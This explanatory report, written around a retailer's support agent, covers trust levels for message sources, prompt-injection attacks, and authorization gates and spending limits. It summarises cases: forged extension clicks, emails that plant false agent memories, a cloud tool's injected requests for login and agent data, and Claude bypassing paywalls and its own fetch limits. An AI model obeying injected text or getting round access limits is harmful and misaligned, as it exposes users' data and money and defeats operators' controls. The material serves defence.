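Filtering protects better and suits a code repository, where the system already records who made each change and most authors are employees. It would be useless for the retailer's inbox, where nearly every author is an outsider. Lineage is also wrong when an employee copies text from a website into an internal document, because the record then lists the employee as the author.

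### How a ranking fails

A sensible trust ranking can still fail if the system misidentifies the author of a text or loses track of who wrote it.

An attacker who has an employee's password can write from the right account in the right workspace and pass every check. The only sign is an unusual request, such as a refund on an order the employee has never handled or a new bank account for a supplier. The agent's logs should make such requests easy to find. Any change to where money or data goes should be confirmed through a different channel, because the attacker can answer questions sent to the stolen account.

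An attacker may not need the password. Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic extension that lets its model Claude act in the user's browser. In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security showed that another extension could start some of Claude for Chrome's tasks by forging a user's click, and The Hacker News (2026) confirmed the flaw by examining the current version. After an earlier flaw let outside callers send any text, Anthropic had already limited them to nine fixed tasks. Three of the nine read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. The extension started them when it detected a click on a certain button, but didn't check the browser's record of whether a person or a script had clicked.

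The attack needed a malicious extension that could already run code on Claude's website. In the default mode, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10. In "Act without asking" mode, the task ran silently, and the rating rose to 9.6. The Hacker News found no fix as of 14 July. The choice of Claude model made no difference because the fault was in the code around the model.

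It was reasonable to give a user's click a high trust level, but the mistake was in what counted as a user's click. The list of nine tasks limited the damage because a forged click could start a listed task but not write a new one, which is a good reason to restrict even staff to listed tasks. An organisation can detect forged starts by logging what triggered each run and looking for runs that match no user action.

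Other researchers found the same weakness elsewhere. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that a single extension could take over AI features in five browser products, including Chrome and Edge. In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described how an extension could make Claude's desktop agent run code, even on a different computer signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, the feature involved, but Weizman argues that other Claude features share its design. For the retailer, this means a message from Dana's chat account may come from any software that can control Dana's browser.

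Agents that store notes can fail in a different way, by forgetting where they learned something. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single email could plant a false memory in a personal agent. The attack succeeded only if the agent stored the false memory, its reply to the user revealed nothing, and the memory changed its behaviour in a later session. The researchers trained a model to write such emails by trying them on a copy of a typical agent, then tested it on 56 new cases using a real mail server.

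The attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the agent checked mail in the background. When a user had asked it to check, the rates were 75% and 48.2%. Simple hand-written attacks never succeeded against either model, so an organisation that tests only those would wrongly conclude that its agent is safe. Existing defences also did poorly, and one that inspected each incoming email missed about 92% of the attacks. The study assumed that users don't look at stored notes or tool calls, which helps the attacker but is realistic for most users.

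Zhang and colleagues think the emails worked because their wording made the agent treat the content as established knowledge rather than a stranger's writing. The text enters at level 0, and a week later the agent reads it as its own note. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the planted note has no effect until the user discusses a sensitive topic such as health or money, and then makes the agent leak the data.

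A note should therefore keep the lowest trust level of anything the agent had read in the run that produced it. A new note from a run that was only supposed to summarise mail is a warning sign. One model in the study, MiniMax-M2.5, stored the false memory in 98.2% of cases when a user was present, but the whole attack succeeded in only 21.4%, mainly because the model described its steps to the user. Ordinary code could report every change to the notes, so that users don't have to rely on the model to mention it.

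Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, presents the forged clicks and the poisoned memory as the same flaw. Both let untrusted input pass as trusted, but forged clicks are addressed by checking clicks and false notes in memory by recording where notes came from. Neither repair fixes the other problem.

In December 2026, a developer using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool found that ordinary queries had begun to return instructions written for AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), agents were instructed to send back the computer's login name, its public internet address, the location of the project's code, and their own task and instructions. The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and found a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. This suggested that the text came from the company's service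 and not from a tampered copy of the tool, although the developer ran the checks from only one machine.

Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent such responses. It said they were a security measure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and promised to stop returning them as prompts. There is no evidence that any agent supplied the data. The company's explanation is incomplete because a single request was enough to trigger the response, although the developer's earlier heavy use may have contributed.

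Under the retailer's scale, answers from an organisation's own cloud provider are level 0, although a ranking by reputation would probably have put the provider near the top. The agent may accept the service's answer about which servers are running, because the organisation has listed that fact, but it may not act on a request that arrives with the answer. The response was also easy to recognise because it was 7,153 bytes of English where the tool normally returned data, and it contained a request for details that no cloud query needs. Code that accepts only the expected fields would have discarded it before it reached the model.

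## How well models keep to a ranking of sources

The easiest way to apply trust levels is to rely on the model to do it. Its developer trains it to rank instructions by where they come from, and the organisation that deploys it adds a few sentences about which text to distrust. This takes almost no new code and can cover cases that nobody listed in advance. But the retailer's scale then works only when the model follows it.

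### The ranking that developers train in

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", in which the model obeys the more trusted source when two instructions conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form, which has three ranks. System messages, which hold the standing instructions, rank highest, followed by the user's messages and then tool outputs. The model recognises each rank by the markers around the text.

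OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Its "chain of command" runs from OpenAI's own rules down to the user. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which tool outputs had no authority by default. An early version of the Spec treated quoted text and attachments the same way, which would cover the thread that Dana forwarded.

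OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new text updates the chain of command and has a part on how memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

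Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, also ranks the parties whose instructions count, but He and colleagues note that this ranking is explicitly not strict. Claude can therefore use judgement in unusual cases, but its behaviour is harder to predict from the document.

Both documents describe what the developers are aiming for. OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes this line as a warning to teams that build on those models.

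A model trained to rank its sources also relies on the surrounding program to label text correctly. When a coding agent hands a job to a helper agent, the program usually delivers the job as a user message, even if the wording came from a stranger's file. He et al. showed this effect with GPT-5.5. The model refused to start a suspicious server when it read the request in a file, while a helper running the same model started the server when the request arrived as a user message. The model followed its ranking both times, but the program had mislabeled the helper's request. The researchers reproduced the problem in all six coding agents they tested.

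### Warnings and delimiters

An organisation can reinforce the ranking by warning the model in its standing instructions not to obey text that tools return. Its code can also put delimiters around that text to mark where it begins and ends.

In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios in which a lower-ranked text conflicts with a higher-ranked one. They ran each configuration five times. In some scenarios, the user contradicts the system message. In most, an email, web page or other tool result contains an instruction that the user never gave. On average, models upheld the system message against the user in 84.6% of cases, but upheld the user's request against tool text in only 69.6%. Doing well at one does not guarantee doing well at the other. Grok 4.20, for example, scored 92.7% against users but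 61.2% against tool text.

This table gives the share of cases in which a model resisted instructions in tool text, at three strengths of warning.

| Model | No warning | Brief warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.1% | 51.3% | 68.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
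| Average of all 32 | 63.4% | 69.3% | 76.2% |

A detailed warning is worth writing because it takes only a paragraph, but its effect ranges from very large to none. Delimiters are also vulnerable, because an attacker can imitate the mark that closes the untrusted text. McCauley and colleagues included attacks of this type and found that the benefit of a warning depended on both the model and how the injected instruction was presented.

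Models were better at refusing forbidden actions than at reporting honestly. They resisted 94% of instructions to close other people's support tickets, but only 45.4% of instructions to misreport what a source said. Misreporting is also harder for the retailer to prevent, because code can block a tool call that closes a ticket but can't easily check whether an answer about a delivery date is true.

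### More than three ranks

The retailer's scale has five levels, and a company with several departments and suppliers might want more. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested models on scales of up to twelve levels. They tagged each instruction with a number and told the model that the lower number wins. About half of the 853 tasks were small programming problems with conflicting style rules, such as indenting by two spaces or by four, and no attempt to deceive the model. The model had to solve the problem and follow the winning rule on every point of style.

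Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the thirteen models and passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. By contrast, OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two ranks.

The scoring makes these results look worse than they are, because one missed rule fails the whole task. Programming tasks had six winning rules on average. A model with an independent 87% chance of following each rule would follow all six in only about 43% of tasks (0.87⁶). Even so, if a model misses one rule in eight, the ranking is too weak to protect refunds.

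Two other findings matter more for anyone considering writing a long scale into a prompt. Accuracy fell as the researchers added ranks and conflicts, by as much as 24.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For five of the six models they checked, at least 8% of the programming tasks switched between pass and fail when they shifted the numbers slightly without changing their order. GPT-5.4's score on the programming tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at the high setting, where it levelled off.

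The retailer should therefore keep its five levels in code. The code already has each message's level, so it can offer the model only the tools allowed at that level. The model then has to do little more than rank the standing instructions above the customer's and not follow instructions found in web pages or attachments.

### Simulated attacks with opposite results

AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests tool-using agents in simulated workplaces, such as a bank and an office. Each test pairs a user task, such as paying a bill, with an injected task, such as sending money to an attacker. The injected task appears in something the agent reads while doing the user task. The benchmark measures attack success rate, which is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the injected task, and utility, which is the share of user tasks it completes. Testers usually measure utility with and without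 an attack.

In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested two recent models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on AgentDojo's banking tasks using one of the benchmark's standard attacks. With no added defence, neither model carried out an injected task in 20 pairs of user and injected tasks. Both completed every user task when there was no attack, but under attack Gemini 3 Flash completed 60% of them and Fable 5 completed none.

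Fable 5 protected the money, but anyone who could plant text could stop the agent's work. A customer who plants text in an email mostly delays their own request. The same text on a supplier's page could delay every customer whose question leads the agent to that page.

Twenty pairs is also a very small sample. If attacks truly succeeded 14% of the time, all 20 would still fail in about one test in twenty. When Kodathala repeated the test with a policy gate, the gate blocked seven tool calls that served the attacker, including payments and password changes. Kodathala also tested spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the model. Gemini 3 Flash then made the attacker's payment in 2 of 20 pairs. This may be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the marking helped.

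Zhang, Fu and colleagues found close to the opposite in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (March 2026). They connected agents to 122 real tools for managing cloud servers, databases, email and files, and wrote 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious ones. They combined each ordinary request with five malicious ones, which gave 500 attack cases per model and setting. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, released between December 2024 and December 2025, without adding any defences.

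Attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average when the agents chose each step after seeing the result of the last, and 79.05% when they wrote a complete plan first and then carried it out. A plan made before the agent reads any hostile text gives it set steps to follow. GPT-5's rate fell from 90.2% to 71.2% with a plan, but DeepSeek-V3's rose slightly, from 85.8% to 87.8%.

Gemini 3 Flash was in both studies, so the age of the models can't explain the gap between them. Attacks on it succeeded in none of Kodathala's 20 undefended pairs and in 94.6% of the step-by-step cases tested by Zhang, Fu and colleagues. The attack texts probably account for much of the difference. AgentDojo's standard attack reuses one public template, which developers have had plenty of time to train against. Zhang, Fu and colleagues had a model rewrite each malicious request to include a plausible reason and fit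 its surroundings. The tools and tasks also differed, so nobody can tell how much each factor contributed. An organisation comparing vendors' scores should ask which attacks were used in the tests.

Kodathala's wider comparison had similar results. It tested 15 models on eight scenarios adapted from incidents with live agents, running each scenario five times and counting a failure if the model made the dangerous call even once. Fable 5 refused all eight, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused four, and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused three. Opus 4.8 was the most expensive model in the group, so price is a poor guide to which models will refuse. Text length can also matter. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused an instruction to leak data in a text of about 500 tokens but tried to follow it when the text had 4,000 or more, so long email threads may be riskier than short tests suggest.

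### Persuasive text and attackers who adapt

In March 2026, OpenAI described an email that outside researchers had used to attack ChatGPT the year before. The email looked like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring and listed ordinary office tasks. One task was to look up an employee's details and submit them to a supposed compliance system, and the email said the reader's assistant had permission. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for research on the day's emails.

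Many vendors sell classifiers meant to separate injections from ordinary content in incoming text. OpenAI argues that these filters usually miss fully developed attacks of this sort. The restructuring email refers to a compliance system that the company doesn't have, and a filter often lacks the context needed to detect such a lie. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier in much the same way.

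Kodathala's results fit this argument but add little to it. A classifier flagged four of the eight attack scenarios, but it was designed to catch harmful content, and these attacks looked like ordinary requests. A filter may still be worth having against crude attacks, though it can't justify giving an agent more access.

OpenAI also reports that most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses. This is evidence that training helps, but it leaves out attacks that succeeded without OpenAI noticing.

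Tests with fixed texts leave out determined attackers, who change a failed text and try again. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built to work this way. The attacker, itself a language model, writes an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, and uses a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions to improve the next version. One email it produced made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only wanted an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent against such attacks and reports that it now detects this one and asks the user what to do. The company still calls firm guarantees "challenging".

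The Decoder also reports that targeted attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 more than 30% of the time in Anthropic's own tests. Newer models do better on many tests, but it is risky to rely on that, because in the study of planted memories in the previous section, a trained attacker often beat models that had resisted every hand-written email.

### Limits that models work around

A model can also break a rule when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from October and earlier that occurred while Claude was working on tasks. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction on a real website instead of stopping. It reached data that a site had put behind a fee or an access token. It also submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and in another case used a basic software flaw to run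 commands on a server. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

These cases show that stating a limit does not enforce it. A notice that data is for paying users works only if the reader obeys it, and an agent trying to finish its task may treat the notice as an obstacle. Limits enforced in code can also have gaps. Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages, so a limit on addresses has to apply to the final destination, after every redirect.

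Tests may exaggerate this kind of failure. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its score considerably, and a wrong explanation lowered it. Because the study is about obstacles, it gives no reason to discount results on prompt injection. But it does mean that a test score can be wrong in either direction, so an organisation also needs to look at its agent's real logs.

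### From a failure rate to a risk

Suppose training reduces an attack's success rate to 0.5% per attempt, which would be lower than most of the results above. Anyone can send 200 emails to a public support address, and if each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent. Sending 200 copies of an email that the model has already resisted is far less likely to succeed than making 200 new attempts. But an attacker who learns from each failure can raise the success rate over time.

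To keep the chance that any of 200 attempts succeeds below 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 independent attempts without a success. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score against tool text in IH-Benchmark is an excellent result, but it comes from about 9,000 attempts built from a fixed set of templates. It therefore can't establish a rate that low, especially for new types of attack.

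Code outside the model can't easily replace training, which makes most attacks fail before any other defence has to act. Training is also often the only protection against a false statement in a reply, because there is no suspicious tool call to block. The retailer has good reason to choose a model that resists injections well and to test it on the retailer's own messages (a later section explains how).

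Training can make a model refuse more often on average, but it can't guarantee that the model will refuse on a particular occasion. A retailer that can tolerate one wrong refund of £50 can let the model judge whether a customer's story makes sense, but if it can't tolerate a wrong refund of £5,000, it has to set the limit in the payment system.

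## Turning a business role into rights to read, act and send

The retailer has to know what its agent's job requires before it can choose a limit for the payment system. A human support worker works out the details from training, colleagues and common sense, but the retailer has to define an agent's job as operations on particular records, precisely enough for ordinary code to check.

### Task templates and the overlap of rights

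1. Write down the tasks that make up the role. The retailer's agent finds parcels, refunds orders, changes delivery addresses and answers general questions.
2. Make a task template for each one, listing what that kind of task may read, change and send.
3. Deny everything that no template names.
4. Give each run only the rights found in all of three places: the template, the agent's own rights and the requester's rights.

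A month of closed tickets gives a better list of tasks than a manager's memory, because it includes the odd jobs that nobody thinks of as part of the role. The rights each task needs are harder to find, since a new agent has no record of past use. *PRISM* (2026), a method for finding the smallest set of rights an agent needs, avoids the need for one by running tasks in a sandbox, a test environment that engineers can reset after every run. The retailer could replay old tickets in the same way and note which records each ticket required.

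Denying by default matters because a customer or colleague will soon complain if the retailer forgets to permit something, whereas the retailer may not find out that it forgot to prohibit something until after the damage is done.

The last step is a set intersection. Write T for the calls the template allows, A for those the agent may ever make, and R for those the requester may ask for. The run gets T ∩ A ∩ R, the calls that belong to all three sets. Suppose a customer asks by matched email for a refund on order 1042:

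- T: read order 1042, refund order 1042, reply to the requester.
- A: read any order, refund any order up to £50, reply to any requester, post in the staff channel.
- R: a lookup or refund of the customer's own orders, 1042 and 1077, and replies to the address on file.

The overlap lets the agent read order 1042, refund up to £50 on it, and reply to the address on file. Without T, the agent could also refund order 1077, which nobody mentioned. Without A, Dana in the support team could have the agent issue a £500 refund. Dana may approve a refund of that size by hand, but the retailer does not want an agent to make one. Without R, one customer could use the agent to read another customer's order.

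R covers what the retailer would do for a person on request, which is more than that person could do alone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two-way limit between users and the operator, the organisation that runs the agent. A user may ask for something the operator prohibits, and an operator may offer tools that a particular user has no right to use.

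The model can safely choose which template fits a message, because a wrong choice cannot expand A or R. If it mistakes a question about a parcel for a refund request, it can still access only that customer's order, and the refund rules still apply.

### Checking a call's arguments

A policy gate is ordinary code that checks each tool call against written rules before the call runs. It has to check the call's arguments as well as the operation's name, because a refund may be right for £30 on one order and wrong for £300 on another.

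*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) sets out a simple form for such rules. Each rule names an operation, allows or forbids it, and gives conditions on its arguments. When the agent makes a call, the gate checks the rules for that operation, prohibitions before permissions, and blocks any call that matches no rule. After blocking a call, it can end the run, ask a person, or return an error that explains the refusal so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

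The retailer's rules for three operations might look like this. The figures here and in the sums that follow are invented.

| Operation | The model supplies | The gate allows the call only if |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Order number | The order belongs to the requester and is the one this run concerns |
| Refund | Order number and amount | The order passes the same check; the warehouse has booked in the return, or the delivery company lists the parcel as lost; the amount is no more than the customer paid, less earlier refunds; the refund stays within the money limits |
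| Reply | Text | The only links lead to the retailer's help pages or the order's tracking page, and the run has sent fewer than three replies |

The payment system always refunds the card used for the purchase, and code fills in the customer's email address, so the model doesn't supply a card number or an email address. Removing an argument is safer than checking it, because the model can't fill it in incorrectly.

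The gate should take its facts from the retailer's records, never from the model. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. An injected email that makes the agent treat a refund as approved by a manager therefore has no effect on the gate. *NOMOS* also gives a reason to word rules as conditions that must hold. If the return record is missing, "refund only if the return is booked in" blocks the call, but "do not refund if the return is outstanding" can let it through.

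A gate also has to be the agent's only way to act. Kodathala connected a gate called aiAuthZ to two agent programs and left their built-in file, web and command-line tools switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gate. Checking every action would add little delay, since the gate took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision.

### The most an attacker could take

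The NCSC's advice to assume that an attacker controls the agent's tools lets the retailer put a figure on its risk. It sets three limits:

- £50 for one refund. Staff handle anything larger.
- £100 for one customer in any 30 days.
- £2,500 for all the agent's refunds in any 24 hours.

The £50 cap alone gives little protection, because an attacker can repeat the call, and 1,000 refunds would cost £50,000. With the £100 customer limit added, the loss depends on how many customers the attacker can reach. If 20,000 customers have recent orders, the loss could still reach £2 million. With all three limits, the most an attacker can take in any 24 hours is £100 for each customer reached, up to a total of £2,500 at 25 customers or more.

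This sum leaves out the checks on returns and lost parcels because those records can be wrong. Including them would lower the figure. The sum also assumes that somebody is watching the agent's refunds. If nobody looks between 9 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, the attacker can use the full total three times, for £7,500. The limit should apply to any 24-hour period, because a total that resets at midnight would allow £5,000 within minutes, half just before midnight and half just after.

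The retailer can lose more than the attacker gains, because refunds go only to the original cards. An attacker with five customer accounts can collect at most £500 a month, and any other wrong refunds go to people who had no part in the attack. The retailer should apply the customer limit to each payment card as well as each account, because anyone can open more accounts.

The limits also have to leave room for normal work. Suppose 54 of the 60 daily refunds are for £50 or less and average £30. They come to £1,620, so the limit on the total leaves room for about 50% more on busy days. The other six go to staff, who need about six minutes to check them. An attacker could still use up the total to delay honest customers, so refunds beyond it should go to staff instead of failing. Kodathala's gate doesn't count refused calls towards a limit, so an attacker can't use up the limit with them.

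Many published designs check each call separately and keep no totals. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named the lack of limits on totals as one of two main gaps. Yu and colleagues saw the consequence in a simulated bank. The user had only asked a question, but an injected instruction led the agent to send a payee $40,000 in four payments of $10,000. The gate allowed all four because the payee was in the account's history and no rule added up the payments.

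### Sending as a separate right

An agent's permission to read something should not imply permission to send it anywhere. In 2026 Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up a personal "CFO" agent to report on his bank accounts once a month. He gave it read-only access to the accounts and told it to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first run, the agent posted the report to the "Exec-team" channel in his company's Slack, where colleagues could see his balance, savings and largest expenses of the month. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) recounts the case, which Mac had described to Business Insider.

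No attacker was involved. Mac had connected his work Slack to another of his agents, and *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that all of his agents ran on one shared cloud computer. Each agent could therefore use every connection Mac had given to any of them. Read-only access protected the money in the accounts but did not keep the balances private.

Mac told the agent in words to report only to him, so the agent had to work out which channel he meant. A template could have named the chat by its internal identifier, which no other channel shares. The gate would then have blocked the Slack post, however similar the channel names were. After the post, Mac disconnected everything, including his calendars and payments.

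An organisation can restrict sending in several ways, and most agents need more than one of them.

| Restriction | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | A misleading draft gets past the employee who sends it | Staff time for every message |
| Replies only to the verified requester | The requester gets false or offensive text | People who write from another address must sign in |
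| Listed recipients | The wrong data goes to someone on the list | Somebody maintains the list, and new recipients wait |
| Fixed forms without free text | The agent picks the wrong form | Unusual questions go to staff |
| Rate limits | A few harmful messages go out | Delays on busy days |
| Link checks | Data leaves in the text of a message | Some useful links fail or need approval |

Replying only to the verified requester suits the retailer best, because the private data in the run belongs to the person who receives the answer. Even if an attacker takes over the run, the reply goes to the address on file. This protects the data only if each run opens just one customer's records, which is why the rule for reading an order comes first. Database limits, covered in a later section, provide a second barrier.

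Fixed forms restrict replies further. For a refund confirmation, the model picks the form and code fills in the order number and amount from the records, so an attacker can at worst cause the retailer to send the wrong standard message. If 400 of the 600 daily replies fit a form, the retailer can concentrate its checks on the 200 that need free text. Posts to the staff channel should also use a form, with an order number and a reason chosen from a list, so that a customer's medical details cannot reach warehouse staff.

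Strangers, who get answers only from the public help pages, need their own template. It can allow replies to any address, because the agent has nothing private to send. The retailer should still limit these replies to, say, 200 a day, or someone could use the agent to send unwanted mail in the retailer's name.

A list of recipients is only as reliable as the process that adds names to it. Yu and colleagues warn that if a gate treats everyone in an account's transaction history as trusted, an attacker may be able to get onto the list by making an unsolicited payment. A list of everyone who has ever emailed the company would be even weaker.

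### Links that carry data out

Restricting the recipient doesn't help if a web address in the message carries the data somewhere else. ChatGPT's defence is the crawler check described earlier, which OpenAI calls Safe Url. OpenAI says that if an address fails, ChatGPT either shows the user what it would transmit and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. A support agent working through a queue has no user present to ask, so the retailer would have to block the request or send it to staff.

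OpenAI chose this approach over a strict list of approved sites partly because a strict list produces frequent warnings, which train people to click through without thinking. Safe Url has a similar problem on a smaller scale. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT asks for confirmation of every link to a site whose owner has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it.

Small leaks are also still possible, because an agent's choice of which public page to open can reveal information. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an independent researcher's review, calls the check a significant improvement but not a complete fix. It suggests preventing an agent from fetching the same address repeatedly in one session, and warns that a good check protects only the features whose developers remember to use it.

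The retailer can be stricter than OpenAI because its replies need very few links. Its code inserts the tracking link and any links to help pages, and removes every other web address from the model's text. A general assistant that people use to browse the web could not work under this rule.

### From a written policy to enforceable rules

Most organisations write their policies in prose, and somebody has to turn them into rules. An engineer can do this by hand, but the work is slow and mistakes are easy to miss.

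In Shi and colleagues' tests, a language model wrote the rules for each task from the user's request. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in utility. The model can propose changes to the rules while the agent works, and a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. Changes that would allow such a call need approval, and the rest take effect immediately. In the tests, 6% of changes needed approval. The 1.0% figure assumes that the approver accepts everything. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every change that needed approval, no attack succeeded.

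*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised an earlier version of Progent because its guarantees depended on correct hand-written rules, and because hostile text could cause an update to loosen those rules. The approval step addresses the loosening problem as long as the approver pays attention, but Progent will still enforce a rule that was written incorrectly. It also checks only tool calls, so it does not catch false statements in the agent's answers.

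Progent checks company rules before task rules, and if a company rule explicitly allows a call, Progent skips the task rules. A company rule that let agents read any order would therefore override a task template that limited the agent to one order. A retailer should think carefully before copying this design. Under the overlap described above, both sets of rules must allow the call.

NOMOS starts from the policy document instead of the user's request. A language model goes through the document five times, turning each clause into candidate rules, and the compiler keeps the rules that appear in a majority of the attempts. Ordinary code then checks whether each rule can work. In a simulated retailer's policy, the clause "authenticate the user before doing anything" became a rule that blocked every operation until the user was authenticated, including the two lookups that perform the authentication,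 so no conversation could have got past that point. The checks found structural faults like this in 13% of the retail candidates and 37% of those for an airline's policy. In a separate trial without the checks, 3 of the 5 retail rules and 8 of the 14 airline rules could not work.

Yu and colleagues then tested the retail rules on a simulated support agent that already had the policy in its instructions. Without the gate, 30.8% of the agent's changes to records broke the policy, compared with 6.9% with the gate. About half of the remaining violations were of two clauses the compiler had missed, one of which said where a refund may go. The researchers' hand-written checker had also missed that clause, until an audit found a refund to the wrong card. A person should therefore check that each clause of the policy has a rule that enforces it.

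AgentDojo comes without policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four simulated workplaces. The agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model.

| Workplace | Attack success, no gate | Reported, with gate | Executed, with gate | Utility, no gate | Utility, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
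| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 0.7% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

"Reported" attacks are those that AgentDojo scores as successes. "Executed" attacks are the reported ones in which a harmful call ran. The two can differ because AgentDojo scores some attacks by the calls the agent tried to make, even if the gate blocked them. With a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, the reported rate on Slack was 10.5%, but the gate blocked every harmful call. Most of the reported successes in travel needed no call, because the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a hotel.

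The executed rate can also understate harm, because it leaves out harmful calls in runs where the attacker's full goal failed. In 8 of 288 banking pairs, the agent followed an attacker's instruction and sent money to someone already in the account's history. In 9 of 560 office pairs with Llama, it deleted the user's own emails or files. An organisation that tests its own gate should therefore also compare its records before and after each run.

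How much the rules reduce utility depends on where the agent finds its targets, because they mostly allow it to write only to people, channels and addresses that the user named. Banking customers usually pay someone they have named or paid before. On Slack, a typical task is to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send it to the team, so the agent has to open a link it found by reading, which is also what an attacker wants it to do. An earlier version of the Slack rules appeared to reduce utility much less, leaving it at 57.1%, because one rule checked an argument that some operations didn't have and so never blocked those operations. All 15 successful attacks on that version exploited this flaw. The rules reduce utility less for the retailer's refunds, since its records already fix the order and the card.

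Yu and colleagues also ran Progent on the banking tasks with their own model. The attack success rate was 5.6%, and utility was 62.5%. Most of the successful attacks involved requests such as paying a bill "like last month". The user had not named an account, so rules based on the request could not restrict the recipient, whereas a company policy could. This is a good reason for an organisation to write its own templates, but the comparison comes from the makers of a rival system, who have not released their code. They also revised their banking policy after seeing it block legitimate tasks, and the difference in utility between the two systems is too small to establish with 16 tasks.

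### Rules that are too wide or too narrow

A rule that is too broad rarely causes complaints, so the retailer has to look for it. The clearest sign is an unused right. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis of several cloud services in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. The retailer could list the rights its agent has not used in 90 days and remove each one unless the right's owner can give a reason to keep it, such as an annual sale or a product recall.

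Usage logs can also make an unnecessary right look necessary. The same paper cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. If the retailer's agent opens the full customer record whenever it needs a delivery date, the log shows regular use of a right it doesn't need. The reviewer therefore has to check whether a narrower operation would have been enough.

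Rules that are too narrow block legitimate work. In Kodathala's 20-pair banking test, the gate let the agent pay only known payees. With no attack under way, utility fell from 100% to 80% for both models because the list blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. One blocked payment can lower utility by 20 points only if the test had about five different user tasks, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But a list of known payees will block every first payment until somebody adds the payee. The retailer's refund rule has a milder form of the same problem. If a customer's bank has closed the card, the agent cannot send the refund, and a member of staff has to arrange it.

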